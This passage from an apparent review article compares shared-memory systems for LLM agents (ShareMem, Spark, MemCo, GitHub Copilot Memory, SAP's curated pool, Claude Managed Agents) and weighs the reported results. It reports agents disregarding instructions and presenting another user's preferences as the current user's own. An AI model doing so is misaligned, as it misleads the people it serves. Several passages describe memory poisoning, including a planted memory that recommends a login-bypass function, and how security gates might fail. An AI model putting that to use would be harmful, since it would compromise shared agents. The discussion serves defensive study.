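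One of the factory-planning tasks shows how sharing can help. The agent had to draw up a 49-week plan, given a combined total of 598.24 hours for the overdue work at the start and the first week's demand. The demand was 98.24 hours, so the overdue work was 500. Without sharing, Kimi's agent entered the full 598.24 hours as overdue work and then added the demand again. Its skill included a reminder to check the total, but only after the plan was finished, and the agent missed the error. With sharing, its skill included a rule to subtract the demand first, and the agent got the answer right. Qwen's client had written that rule for a particular week after an earlier task, and had later reworded it to apply to any starting week.

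Sharing also kept the libraries shorter. By the end, Kimi's factory-planning skill had 134 lines, compared with 207 when Kimi worked alone and kept adding warnings after failures. Shorter skills cost less to read. Yang and colleagues report that sharing cut the clients' bill per completed task by 11% for Qwen, 33% for GLM and 37% for Kimi. These figures leave out the cost of the model on the server.

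### One library for everyone or one for each client

SkillClaw gives all its users the same skills. To find out whether separate libraries work better, Yang and colleagues tested a version of FederatedSkill that wrote one skill for each family and gave it to all three clients. The test covered five of the 20 families, with 41 tasks in total, and the clients used different models but the same harness. The results are easier to compare as numbers of completed tasks than as the percentages they reported.

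| Model | Alone | With a common skill | With a personal library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

The paper's introduction gives the average benefit of personal libraries as 12.2%. This is again in percentage points and is the average over the five families for Kimi alone. The other two models gained 9.8 points each, so the average across all three was about 10.6. The difference still matters, because the common skills helped the clients complete only five more tasks in total than they had alone, while the personal libraries added another 13.

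This result calls for caution because the five families happen to include none of the cases in which sharing made a client worse in this setting. The version with common skills also lacked the server's notes on each client, so some of the difference may come from the notes rather than from separate libraries. Because the three clients used different models, the test doesn't show whether identical agents need their own libraries, though they might benefit from them if their users do different kinds of work.

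Personal libraries can also limit the damage from a flawed lesson. In a family of tasks about comparing two versions of a record, the GLM client wrote a table of the field names that earlier tasks had required for subjects such as shops and schools. The server copied the table to Kimi's library but not to Qwen's. The next task concerned computer hardware, which wasn't in the table. Kimi's agent failed because it used the general label "removed_ids" instead of the required "decommissioned_servers." Qwen's agent, which didn't have the table, took the labels from the task itself and passed. GLM's client had the table but passed every task in the family, so the same text can evidently mislead one model and not another.

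With a common library, all three clients would have received the table. But the server hadn't detected that the table was flawed, and it could just as easily have sent a bad lesson to everyone. Separate libraries also make a lesson harder to retract, because the server may have reworded it differently for each client, and an operator would have to trace every version through the log of changes. The server's work also grows with each client, since its model revises every library individually. With thousands of users, an operator might do better to keep one library for each model or type of work.

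## ShareMem and Spark: measuring when shared lessons help

FederatedSkill's three clients all worked on the same kinds of tasks, so each could use much of what the others learned. ShareMem, which researchers in Shanghai and Singapore published in September 2026, gives a better idea of when sharing helps. The researchers compared it with private memory on three benchmarks, then varied how much relevant experience each user already had and how reliable that experience was. In the main tests, sharing added 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The gain disappeared when users already had experience with the websites they needed.

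### Shared procedures and private preferences

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* describes ShareMem as a memory system for an organization in which every employee has a personal agent. The employees' tasks overlap, but their preferences differ. For example, they may all be able to use the same procedure for writing a certain kind of program but prefer different rules for naming functions. ShareMem therefore stores procedures separately from preferences. A shared lesson describes a procedure in a few steps and lists the preferences the agent should look up, such as the seat class for a flight. The user's actual preference, such as "economy," stays in a store that only that user's agent can search.

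Lessons reach the pool in two stages. After a task, a model compares the trajectory with up to five similar lessons in the user's own memory and decides whether to change that memory. Its instructions are to replace names, dates, prices and other specific values with placeholders. The model moves on to the pool only if it changes the user's memory. It then compares that change with up to five similar lessons in the pool and decides separately what to do there.

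At the start of a task, ShareMem searches the user's lessons and the pool together and gives the agent at most five lessons in total. For a task on a website, lessons about that site come first, and lessons about other sites fill any remaining places. The agent also receives up to ten of its user's preferences and can search for more as it works.

### Gains over private memory

The researchers ran each test with and without the pool, so the difference between the scores measures the effect of sharing. In Mind2Web, an agent looks at recorded pages from real websites and chooses what to click or type at each step. VitaBench 2.0 has 56 users with 771 tasks in delivery, in-store services and travel. MemoryCode tests whether an agent's code follows the rules a user gave in earlier sessions. Some of those rules have since changed.

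| Model | Mind2Web: correct steps (%) | VitaBench 2.0: completed tasks (%) | MemoryCode: score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1 → 47.2 (+4.10) | 26.9 → 29.1 (+2.16) | 66.4 → 69.3 (+2.91) |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.2 → 48.0 (+3.79) | 22.6 → 25.0 (+2.46) | 78.4 → 78.5 (+0.16) |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.7 → 43.1 (+2.46) | 18.3 → 19.7 (+1.34) | 56.2 → 57.6 (+1.39) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3 → 47.6 (+2.35) | 21.9 → 23.1 (+1.25) | 68.1 → 69.0 (+0.94) |

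All 12 scores improved, though some gains are small enough to be due to chance. A user's own memory usually helped more than the pool. On Mind2Web, private lessons raised Qwen's score by 6.2 points, and the pool added another 4.1. On VitaBench, Qwen completed 7.0% of tasks with no memory and 26.9% with access to the user's preferences. Adding the user's own lessons made no difference, but adding the pool raised the rate to 29.1%.

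### Users who already have the experience

The Mind2Web results come from a setup that favors sharing. The researchers divided 1,009 training tasks among 20 simulated users so that no user had experience with the websites in their own test tasks. For each of those sites, another user had all the experience, which was available only through the pool.

The researchers then gave the same training and test tasks to different users and repeated the test with Qwen. When users had experience with the right website for 49.6% of their test tasks, the gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. When they had it for 98.8%, the result was 0.13 points lower with sharing than without, effectively no difference. The gain shrank in this order in all three repetitions.

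The pool therefore helped mainly by supplying experience that users lacked. In a real fleet, new users and people attempting unfamiliar tasks should gain the most. Someone who has used the same few services for a year may gain very little, because their agent has probably learned the common lessons already. They could still benefit from lessons about rare faults, which a single user may not encounter for years.

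### Spark and tasks that come back

Tablan and colleagues' test of Spark at a simulated bank also shows how much the gain depends on relevant experience. Their agent attempted each of the 97 tasks once per round for four rounds. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, but they had no clear effect. In that round, Mistral Large passed 6 tasks without memory, 5 with memory when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 9 with memory when it also received the correct actions after each failure.

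The improvement came when the same tasks returned. With corrections, the agent passed 18 tasks in the second round, 16 in the third and 23 in the fourth. With only a verdict of success or failure, it reached 14 by the fourth round, while the agent without memory did not improve. Over all four rounds, the success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. The rates with verdicts and corrections were 1.6 and 2.6 times the rate without memory, but these ratios look large partly because the starting rate was so low.

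Corrections helped most with tasks the agent could not solve alone. Without memory, it failed 84 of the 97 tasks in every round. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections but only 5 with verdicts, since a verdict can rule out one approach but doesn't provide another. But the agent that received only verdicts was more consistent. After passing a task, it passed again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections. The agent with corrections had taken on harder tasks, which may explain some of this difference.

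A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, also benefited, succeeding in 24.8% of attempts without memory and 39.7% with corrections. Tablan and colleagues then let each model read the other's finished store without adding to it. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% with Sonnet's lessons, above the 17.0% it had reached while building its own store. Sonnet's rose to 31.4% with Mistral's lessons. Lessons from a weaker model can evidently help a stronger one, although Mistral's also contained correct answers it had received after failing.

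How much the agents learned beyond those answers is unclear. After a failure, the agent had to copy the exact correct actions into its lesson, and the system rejected any lesson that lacked important details. Tablan and colleagues argue that the store held more than memorized answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the lessons worked for another model. But the other model faced the same 97 tasks, so memorized answers would have helped it too. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test new types of task.

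The feedback was also perfect, because the benchmark's grader checks the final state of the bank's database against a known answer. A real bank might learn of a mistake weeks later or never, and an employee's correction could be wrong. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they were testing their own company's product. They released their data and test software, so other researchers can check the results.

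### Learning from agents' own runs

ShareMem measures what happens when the experience is less reliable than a verified correction. In the main Mind2Web test, lessons came from human demonstrations. This experiment replaced some or all of those demonstrations with Qwen's own attempts at the same tasks, including its mistakes.

| Training tasks with a human demonstration | Private memory | With the pool | Gain from sharing in points |
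|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.92% | 46.60% | 4.68 |
| 75% | 42.12% | 44.35% | 2.23 |
| 50% | 41.68% | 44.12% | 2.44 |
| 25% | 40.69% | 41.42% | 0.73 |
| None | 40.39% | 40.70% | 0.31 |

Replacing all the demonstrations lowered results by 5.90 points for agents with the pool and by only 1.53 for those with private memory. The researchers reject the conclusion that private memory is less vulnerable to bad data, because users in this test had no experience with the websites their tasks involved. Their private lessons all came from other sites, whereas the pool usually supplied lessons about the site in question. A mistaken lesson about one airline's date menu can ruin a booking on that airline's site but is unlikely to matter elsewhere. A fairer comparison would also include lessons from the relevant site in private memory.

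The last row is the most relevant to deployed agents, because they learn mainly from their own work. If nobody filters out bad attempts, sharing may offer almost no advantage.

In *CoMIC*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found mixed results when weak agents learned from each other. The agents ran on Mistral-7B, a small model, while a larger model reviewed their trajectories and sent back advice. On three of five benchmarks, the agents completed a smaller share of their subgoals with this advice than when they worked alone. On Jericho, a set of text adventure games, the share fell from 8.9% to 6.3%. When an agent running the stronger GPT-4 Turbo also contributed, the weak agents reached 11.6%. The same happened on one planning test, Gripper, but on another, Tyreworld, the weak agents stayed below the score they had reached alone.

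Sharing among weak agents did help on Blocksworld, where agents stack blocks in a given order, raising progress from 6.7% to 32.2%. Each benchmark had only 10 or 20 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also admitted lessons from weak agents only if the reviewing model's confidence, after deductions for thin evidence, reached 0.75, compared with 0.60 for lessons from strong agents.

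### How strict the admission check should be

A stricter check excludes more bad lessons from the pool, but also more good ones. ShareMem measured this trade-off by starting Qwen agents with empty memories on Mind2Web and letting them learn from their own attempts at the 252 test tasks. An attempt could contribute a lesson only if enough of its steps were correct.

| Correct steps required | Attempts admitted to the shared system | Websites covered by the pool | Private memory | With the pool |
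|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 58 | 37.25% | 37.92% |
| 75% | 80 | 36 | 37.10% | 38.94% |
| 90% | 43 | 23 | 36.22% | 38.97% |
| 99.9% | 34 | 15 | 34.69% | 37.75% |

Agents using the pool did best when the check required 75% or 90% correct steps. Almost perfect attempts were so rare that the strictest check left most websites without any lessons. Strict checks hurt private memory more, because each user had only about a dozen attempts to learn from. A fleet can be more selective because its members together produce many more attempts.

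Even the best result was only about 2 points above the 36.9% that Qwen scored without memory. The check also relied on the benchmark's record of the correct action for every step, which it would not have in practice.

### Why a larger pool can do worse

Using Qwen and three sets of MemoryCode dialogues, the researchers also compared ShareMem's edited pool with one where the model could add lessons but not revise or remove them. The add-only pools ended with 462 to 493 lessons, while ShareMem's ended with 40, 17 and 1. ShareMem scored higher on all three sets, averaging 69.3 compared with 65.7. An agent with only private memory, which the model could edit, scored 66.4, so sharing hundreds of unedited lessons was no better than not sharing.

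Many of the extra lessons repeated each other. When the researchers grouped lessons by wording, the growing pools had seven to nine lessons per group, while the edited pools had at most two. Near-duplicates could therefore fill all five places in an agent's selection. Pool size may not explain the whole difference, though, because the model in the growing version also wrote new lessons without seeing the existing ones.

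Another version skipped the user's own memory and updated the pool directly from every session. It produced 67 to 82 lessons and an average score of 65.6. It also processed about twice as much text in total, since the model had to compare every session with the pool. The private stage reduced the amount of text processed by filtering out sessions that had nothing new.

Agents could do well with a single shared lesson. In MemoryCode, much of a lesson's value may come from reminding the agent which of the user's rules to look up. Private and shared lessons together added 9.5 points when agents could search for preferences while writing code, but 1.4 points when agents received preferences only at the start.

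### Agents that follow someone else's preferences

ShareMem keeps preferences private partly because agents misuse other users' preferences. In another version, agents could also see those preferences. The system labeled each preference with its owner and reserved at least seven of the ten places for the current user's preferences when enough were available. Agents were instructed to treat other users' preferences only as hints and not to copy them.

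The agents sometimes copied them anyway. One user's preferences specified milk tea with extra ice, but the agent ordered it hot because another user had previously done so, and described this as the current user's own preference. An agent booking flights to Seoul bought a business-class ticket because a different user preferred business class. For all four models, average scores on VitaBench and MemoryCode were lower than with ShareMem.

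To estimate how often this happened, the researchers had a Qwen model review the failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. The model confirmed misuse in 3.5% of the failures on VitaBench and 3.4% on MemoryCode. The rate reached 10.7% for Gemma on MemoryCode. The researchers counted a case only if the Qwen model reached the same verdict three times, but they did not measure how many cases the model's first screening missed.

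ShareMem avoids the problem by preventing agents from searching other users' preferences. The experiment also suggests that relying on labels elsewhere in a pool is risky, because agents that ignore a label marking a preference as someone else's may also ignore one marking a lesson as untested.

### Lessons from a different environment

A lesson can also fail because the receiving agent works in a different environment. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sharing the general part of a lesson and keeping the local details with the agent that learned it. For example, an agent in a simulated kitchen keeps a note of where the kettle is but shares the procedure of filling a container and then heating it. The shared version refers to objects by their role in the task, so other agents can apply it to whatever objects they have.

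MemCo adds a procedure to its pool only if a cautious estimate of the procedure's success rate is at least 0.35. Each task that used the procedure counts as one vote for or against it. The estimate is the lower limit of a Wilson confidence interval, which is lower when there are fewer votes at the same success rate. One success out of one gives about 0.27, which is too low, while two out of two give 0.43 and three out of four give 0.36. Compared with using the plain success rate, this rule reduced the pool from 736 entries to 426 and improved results by 1 to 2 points. However, the votes can all come from one agent and may all support the same mistake.

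Liao and colleagues tested MemCo on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with four agents that had each gathered experience in a different part of the benchmark. In homes with unfamiliar layouts, agents running Qwen3-32B completed 89.6% of tasks with only their own detailed memories, 97.1% with only the shared procedures and 97.9% with both. The shared procedures came from more agents, but they were also more general than the agents' own memories, so it's unclear from this test how much of the gain came from pooling. An agent might have done nearly as well by generalizing its own lessons.

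The benefit also depended on the model. With the small Qwen3-4B, MemCo completed 82.8% of tasks in unfamiliar homes, compared with 57.7% for the next-best memory system. The paper describes this difference of 25 percentage points as a 43.47% improvement, measured relative to the lower score. With GPT-4o-mini, MemCo completed 50.0%, hardly more than the 49.3% for G-Memory, an earlier shared memory.

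Agents also needed help choosing which lessons to apply. MemCo normally compares each entry with the goal, the agent's progress and what the agent can currently see and do. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a bathroom has to clean a bar of soap and put it away. MemCo keeps the shared procedure of cleaning an object before storing it and applies it to the bathroom basin, but discards an instruction to go to the kitchen sink because the agent has no such action available. When Liao and colleagues skipped this comparison and gave agents five local and five shared entries at each step, the success rate in unfamiliar homes fell by 16 points to about 82%, lower than with local memory alone.

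## GitHub Copilot Memory: checking a lesson when it is used

An agent using MemCo looks at its surroundings to decide whether a lesson fits, and one using Copilot Memory should also check whether the lesson is still true. Each lesson in the pool lists the lines of code that support it, and the agent should open those lines before relying on the lesson. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many developers keep their code, built the system for Copilot, its set of coding agents. GitHub has published results from real users, whereas the tests of SkillClaw, ShareMem and Spark all used simulated users.

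### One pool for each repository

Each pool covers one repository, which holds a project's code and its history. The lessons are short facts, such as coding conventions, build commands and decisions about the software's structure. GitHub's *About GitHub Copilot Memory* lists three agents that write and read them. The cloud agent carries out tasks developers assign it, the code review agent comments on proposed changes, and Copilot CLI works in a developer's terminal. Agents in Microsoft's code editor VS Code now share the same pool, according to *Use memory with agents in VS Code*.

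An agent can store a fact only while working for someone who has permission to change the repository's code. Agents working for anyone who can read the repository can then use the fact, as long as that person has Copilot Memory turned on. Facts never carry over to another repository, which confines bad lessons to one project but also keeps good ones from spreading. If an agent learns that a payment service returns 200 for failed payments, agents on the same company's other projects have to find that out for themselves.

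Like ShareMem, Copilot Memory stores preferences separately from shared knowledge. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) describes a store, added in May, for preferences such as how a developer likes to phrase descriptions of changes. These apply across the developer's projects and don't affect anyone else.

GitHub's *Copilot memory early access for Pro and Pro+* (2025) introduced the system in December 2025 as a feature that users had to turn on. In March 2026, GitHub turned it on by default for people on those two individual plans, as *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* announced. At companies, an administrator must still allow it first, and each employee can then opt out.

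### Three version numbers that have to match

Tiferet Gazit, an engineer at GitHub, explains the check with an example in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. An experienced developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. The change updates the version number of the project's API, the interface that other programs use to communicate with it. It sets the number to "v2.1.4" in three places: line 12 of a client file, line 8 of a server file and line 37 of the documentation.

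The code review agent concludes that the version numbers have to match and stores this as a fact, with citations to the three lines. The reason it adds is that mismatched versions can cause failures or subtle bugs.

Later, another agent has to change the version number. At the start of its session, Copilot adds the repository's most recent memories to its context, including this one. The agent checks the three cited places before acting. If they still support the fact, it updates all three numbers and renews the memory. In the original design, agents renewed a memory by storing it again with a new date, while agents in VS Code can now upvote the existing entry. If the code contradicts the memory, or a cited line no longer exists, the agent stores a corrected version and can downvote the old one. The code review agent can use the same fact to warn a new developer who has changed only one of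 the numbers.

The check still takes judgment. Suppose the agent finds "v2.1.4" in two places and "v2.2.0" in the third. The team may have decided that the numbers no longer need to match, in which case the memory is out of date. Or someone may have forgotten to change the other two, which is the mistake the memory should prevent. The code looks the same in both cases, so an agent that always trusted the code over the memory would wrongly change a good lesson because of a bug.

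### Why GitHub did not curate the pool centrally

GitHub considered running a separate service to merge duplicate memories, settle conflicts between them and remove old ones. Gazit gives two reasons for not starting there. At GitHub's scale, such a service would be complex to build and expensive to run, since language models would do much of the work. Agents would still have to reconcile memories with the code when they read them.

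Agents would still need to check a lesson when they use it because a repository has no single current state. Developers work on branches, parallel versions of the code that they may later merge or abandon. A rule for naming log files can be correct on one branch and wrong on another. A central curator would have to pick one answer or track every branch, while an agent only has to look at its own branch.

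The check also takes little work. Discovering that three version numbers belong together might require searching the whole project, but confirming it takes three short reads. Gazit reports that these reads added no significant delay in GitHub's tests. However, every agent that wants to use the lesson has to repeat them, and agents may have to keep rejecting the same bad memory until someone removes it, whereas central curation would do that work once.

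*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) supports GitHub's approach, recommending that agents treat a retrieved memory as a hypothesis until they have checked it against the live environment. An outdated memory seldom looks outdated, so an agent that skips the check tends to act on it with confidence. *STALE* (2026) instead has the system do most of the work when it saves a new memory, by deciding which earlier memories the new one has made obsolete and blocking agents from relying on them. This should work well for facts with one current answer, such as a customer's address. It is less suited to code with dozens of open branches, but it would spare agents from repeatedly discovering that the same fact is outdated.

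### What expires after 28 days

GitHub deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days. When an agent successfully checks and uses a fact, the 28 days may start again.

This clears out lessons about parts of the code that nobody works on, without anyone having to check whether they are still true. It also deletes good lessons about rare problems. If a problem comes up at random once a week on average, the chance that the next case is more than 28 days away is only about 2%. For a problem that comes up every 90 days on average, the chance is 73%, so the lesson will usually be gone before anyone needs it. A fleet has its greatest advantage over a single agent in handling rare faults, and Copilot's pools will tend to lose the lessons about them.

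Expiry does little to remove a false lesson that agents keep accepting, because each use can renew it. *ERRAND* (2026) cites research on a similar problem in systems that rate memories by their past success, where the entries that agents reuse most get inflated confidence.

A person who spots a false lesson can ask the agent to forget it, but this only downvotes the memory. To delete it for everyone, an administrator has to remove it in the repository's settings. Administrators can also turn memory off for a whole repository. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) notes that this stops agents from storing and reading facts but doesn't delete the existing ones. Neither step repairs code that agents already wrote by following a bad lesson.

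### Results in code review and daily use

In its first test of memory, GitHub had agents work through a variety of old tasks in each test repository and store whatever they thought worth remembering. It deliberately gave this pool an unusually large share of memories from branches that developers had abandoned or closed without merging, since those were more likely to be wrong. The code review agent then reviewed later pull requests with and without the pool.

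In code review, memory raised precision (the share of the agent's comments that point out real problems) by 3% and recall (the share of real problems that it finds) by 4%. Gazit doesn't give the starting values or explain how GitHub decided which problems were real. The increases are probably in percentage points, because she also describes a rise from 83% to 90% as a 7% increase. The gains are small but encouraging, since a pool with so many doubtful memories could easily have made reviews worse.

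GitHub then ran A/B tests comparing users who had the memory feature with users who didn't. Developers merged 90% of pull requests from the coding agent, now called the cloud agent, when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For code review, 77% of the feedback on the agent's comments was positive with memory and 75% without it.

Gazit reports a p-value below 0.00001 for each difference. If memory had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than once in 100,000 tests. She doesn't report how many users, pull requests or comments the tests included, how long they ran or how GitHub assigned users to the two groups.

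We can roughly estimate the minimum sample sizes from the p-values. If the two groups were the same size and the results were independent, the difference in merge rates would require about 900 pull requests per group, and the difference in feedback about 18,000 ratings per group. But results from the same developer or project tend to be alike. If GitHub treated them as independent, the p-values make the findings look more certain than they are.

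The outcomes are also indirect measures of quality. Developers sometimes merge faulty code, and the people who rate a comment may not be typical of its readers. An agent that follows the team's naming rules could get more of its work merged without making fewer errors.

The A/B tests compared memory with no memory, so they can't show how much of the gain came from pooling. A developer working alone on a project can benefit from Copilot Memory without learning anything from anyone else. ShareMem avoided this problem by comparing its pool with private memory. GitHub also didn't publish a comparison with agents that used memories without checking them, so the value of the check is unknown. The figures date from when users had to opt in, so they may not hold for the wider group that now has memory by default.

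### The planted memories

GitHub tested the check more directly by planting false memories in repositories. Each one contradicted the code and cited lines that were irrelevant or didn't exist. Gazit reports that in every case the agents checked the citations, noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory. She doesn't give the number of cases or name the models.

These memories were easy to catch because each had two faults, and an agent needed to notice only one. An agent that tried to open a missing file would know something was wrong without understanding the code. The test does show that agents followed the instruction to check. They might not have, since ShareMem's agents sometimes ignored an instruction not to copy other users' preferences.

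A false lesson with a plausible citation would be much harder to spot. Suppose a project has a function that skips the login check so that automatic tests run faster. A memory recommends the function for all new pages and cites the line that defines it. The line exists, and the function does what the memory describes. To reject the lesson, the agent would have to look beyond the cited line and work out that only the tests should use the function. An attacker could plant such a memory, or an agent could write it by mistake after seeing the function in a few files.

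A citation can also remain correct after a team has changed its mind. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies memories that still link to the right source after a newer record has overruled that source. For example, a team may announce in a new document that it is replacing its logging library. Until someone removes the old one, a memory recommending it will still point to working code.

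Code can't confirm some useful advice, such as the lesson about the payment service. An agent could cite the part of the program that reads the "error" field, but that shows only how the program handles replies. To confirm how the service behaves today, the agent would need a reply from the service itself. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) concludes from earlier research that agents can repair stored knowledge when they get an outside signal, such as a test result or a tool's response, and attributes the repair to that signal rather than to the model's own reflection. Copilot's check provides such a signal for facts about code, but not for a rule such as "ask the operations team before deploying on a Friday."

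Even when the right code is available, a model has to decide whether that code supports the lesson. *ERRAND* cites several studies in which models that checked their own knowledge accepted too much of it. Copilot's agents have code to compare against, which should help. But the check is still an instruction in a prompt, and the agent has already read the memory by the time it opens the files. The published tests don't support a claim as strong as GitHub's in its March announcement, that "stale or inaccurate context is never used."

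*EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, leaves less to the model's judgment by tying each claim to the exact content used to verify it and withdrawing the claim once it becomes stale. This would catch a change that an agent might overlook, but not the error in the login example, where the code stays the same and the lesson was wrong from the start.

The evidence for a memory can also become less independent of it over time. If agents follow a mistaken naming rule from memory and developers merge the result, the repository soon contains many examples of that rule. The next agent to check the rule will find those examples and take them as support, even though they were all written by agents that had read the same memory.

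Human review can help with these cases. The VS Code documentation advises teams to keep rules that contributors depend on in the project's documents or instruction files, where every change goes through normal review. VS Code also has an experimental setting that stores memories in a file inside the repository. Developers can then read a new lesson in a pull request before it reaches their colleagues' agents, if they notice the file among the other changes.

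## SAP and Anthropic: one curated memory for an organization

GitHub leaves most of the checking to the agent that reads a lesson. The business software company SAP does more of it before other teams' agents can find the lesson, using language models to rewrite, scan and compare each one. Anthropic's hosted agents can write directly to a shared store, and a separate process can reorganize it later.

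### From a notes file to a shared memory

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system that some teams at SAP already use. The system collects knowledge about topics such as internal programming languages, which may be missing entirely from the public text that models learn from.

Each developer's coding assistant keeps notes in a few designated text files. Suppose the assistant records the earlier lesson about the payment service and adds that the real result is in the "error" field. When it finishes its task, a small program on the developer's computer compares the notes with an earlier copy. The program extracts the changed lines, with five lines on either side and the headings above them, and asks the developer for permission to send them. SAP considered comparing the files on a server, but the server would have had to store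 or repeatedly receive each developer's raw notes.

The assistant has to write a lesson down, and SAP has to instruct it to do so. Unlike agents in some public pools, it doesn't have to decide whether the lesson is worth sharing.

On the server, Claude Sonnet 4.5 discards changes that are unclear without more context and rewrites the rest as questions and answers. The payment note might become "How can I tell whether a payment went through?" with the answer "Read the 'error' field, because the service returns 200 either way." The model can include an example copied from the note, along with any caveats, but may not add claims the note doesn't support. This format makes searching easier because a developer's question seldom looks like a raw note. Searches weight the stored question at 70% and the answer at 30%. The answer is included because an agent may search for an error message or function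 name that appears only there.

A security gate then scans the memory for passwords, personal data, unsafe code, risky software packages and dangerous commands. It can accept, rewrite or drop the memory. Another step compares the memory with up to five similar entries and rejects it if it is a duplicate or has little value. If the memory passes, the system links it to related entries, gives it a trust score and stores it.

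None of these steps tests the advice. The gate checks that the memory agrees with the original note, but if the note is wrong, the memory will be wrong too. The developer who approves the note might spot the mistake, but SAP asks for permission to share the note, not for a technical review. Dhanyamraju and Raghav therefore expect developers to inspect and test whatever an agent does with a memory, much as GitHub relies on a check when a memory is used.

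### What 900 contributions produced

By July 22, 2026, the system had processed 900 contributions, 483 of which produced at least one memory. The pool contained 1,144 memories covering 35 tools and frameworks, and all but 44 had a link to another memory.

SAP's logs don't record which step stopped the 417 unsuccessful contributions. Developers reviewed some of them and found that almost all repeated existing knowledge. If the rest were similar, different projects often run into the same problems, which is when sharing should help most. The repetition could also mean that assistants keep relearning lessons they could have found in the pool. The trust score doesn't count these repeats, even though an independent rediscovery is some evidence that a lesson is right.

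These figures measure only how much the system stored. Dhanyamraju and Raghav had not yet measured how it affected coding work or whether searches returned relevant memories.

### The security gate and its 56 test cases

Dhanyamraju and Raghav tested the gate on 56 invented memories. They planted a risk in 33 of them, such as a secret key or a database query that an attacker could manipulate. The other 23 were harmless, though some looked much like the risky ones. The researchers ran the whole set three times, for a total of 168 decisions.

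The gate never accepted a risky memory without removing the danger or adding a warning. It blocked a harmless memory once and added optional or unnecessary warnings to harmless memories 20 times. Of the 99 decisions on risky memories, 87 matched the test's expected answer. The researchers classed the other 12 as "cautious," but that category includes cases where the gate only added a warning when it should have blocked or rewritten the memory. Agents may ignore a warning, as ShareMem's agents sometimes did with labels.

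With only 33 risky memories, the test could easily have missed an occasional failure. Even with a random sample of real threats, a gate that let through 1 risky memory in 12 would have about a 6% chance of catching all 33. These memories were not a random sample. Dhanyamraju and Raghav point out that the system's own developers wrote the cases and decided which outcomes were acceptable, so the test may omit the same threats that the gate misses. No one tried to design an attack to get around the gate, either.

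The test also covered dangerous content rather than false advice. The gate might well accept a memory that tells agents to resend a payment whenever the reply contains the word "error", because that memory contains no password or unsafe code.

### Why five complaints barely lower the score

SAP relies on votes to expose a bad memory after it enters the pool. Agents and people can vote for or against a memory, with one vote per account in each group. The system combines the votes in a formula:

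B = (vR + mC)/(v + m)

Here *v* is the number of votes and *R* is the share that are positive. *C* is the memory's value before anyone has voted, and *m* is the number of votes that value counts as.

Suppose *C* is 0.7 and *m* is 10. The memory starts at 0.70, as if it had already received seven positive votes and three negative ones. If its first five real votes are all negative, B falls to (0 + 7)/(5 + 10), or 0.47, which is still near the middle of the scale.

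SAP's own settings start lower, with *C* at 0.5, and *m* at 10 for agents' votes and 3 for people's. The votes also make up only part of the trust score, which runs from 0 to 10. Agents' votes contribute up to 4 points and people's votes up to 2. A memory gets 2 points for a working example, 1 for caveats and 1 for being recent. The point for recency starts to shrink after 30 days and disappears after two years. A new memory with an example and caveats therefore starts at 7.0, and negative votes from agents lower it slowly:

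| Negative votes from agents | B for agents' votes | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.2 |

A new memory with an example and caveats can't fall below 4.0, even if people vote against it too. A new memory with neither starts at 4.0, so a lesson that everyone has rejected can score as high as one that nobody has tried. Dhanyamraju and Raghav don't describe a score at which the system withdraws a memory, and the search settings they list don't use the score. The score seems to serve mainly as information for the agent or person reading the memory.

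The score is designed to change slowly. Positive votes from three agents and one person raise it only from 7.0 to 7.7, so a few accounts can't easily promote a bad memory. But the score responds just as slowly to honest complaints. Chard and colleagues also limited the effect of a single rating in Cairn to make it harder for a few accounts to promote a bad memory.

Dhanyamraju and Raghav warn that agents may receive a wrong memory that doesn't look suspicious until enough agents vote against it. If one in 20 misled agents votes against the memory, it will take about 100 failures on average to collect five negative votes. It could take longer, because voting is an extra step and some agents won't realize that anything went wrong. An agent that confirms an unpaid order may even vote for the advice that misled it. SAP could respond faster by suspending any memory that receives two or three complaints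 until a person reviews it, but malicious users could then suppress good memories with false complaints.

### Shared stores in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service on which companies run their own agents. The agents save memories in a store, which is a folder of text files they edit with the same tools they use for other files. Any change an agent makes reaches the other sessions that share the store. The service's documentation describes no check on the content of a memory before the agent saves it.

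The company's developers can control which agents can write to each store. Anthropic lets them attach up to eight stores to a session and make each one writable or read-only. They could, for example, give every agent a read-only store of company procedures and a writable store for its own user. The file system enforces the restriction, so an agent can't ignore it as it might ignore an instruction. However, stores are writable by default, so a mistaken note in a shared store can reach other agents without anyone's approval.

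Developers can read and edit any memory through a web console or a programming interface. They can undo a change by copying back an earlier version. They can remove sensitive text from an old version while keeping the record of who changed it. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, though it always keeps the recent versions of a memory that still exists. If agents edit a memory often, the last correct version may be deleted before anyone notices a mistake.

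The session logs also record when an agent opens a memory file, so developers can find the sessions that read a bad memory. They would still have to repair whatever the agents did based on it.

### Reorganizing a store between sessions

A memory store can fill up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated notes. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called "dreaming" to deal with this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026). The feature is still a research preview.

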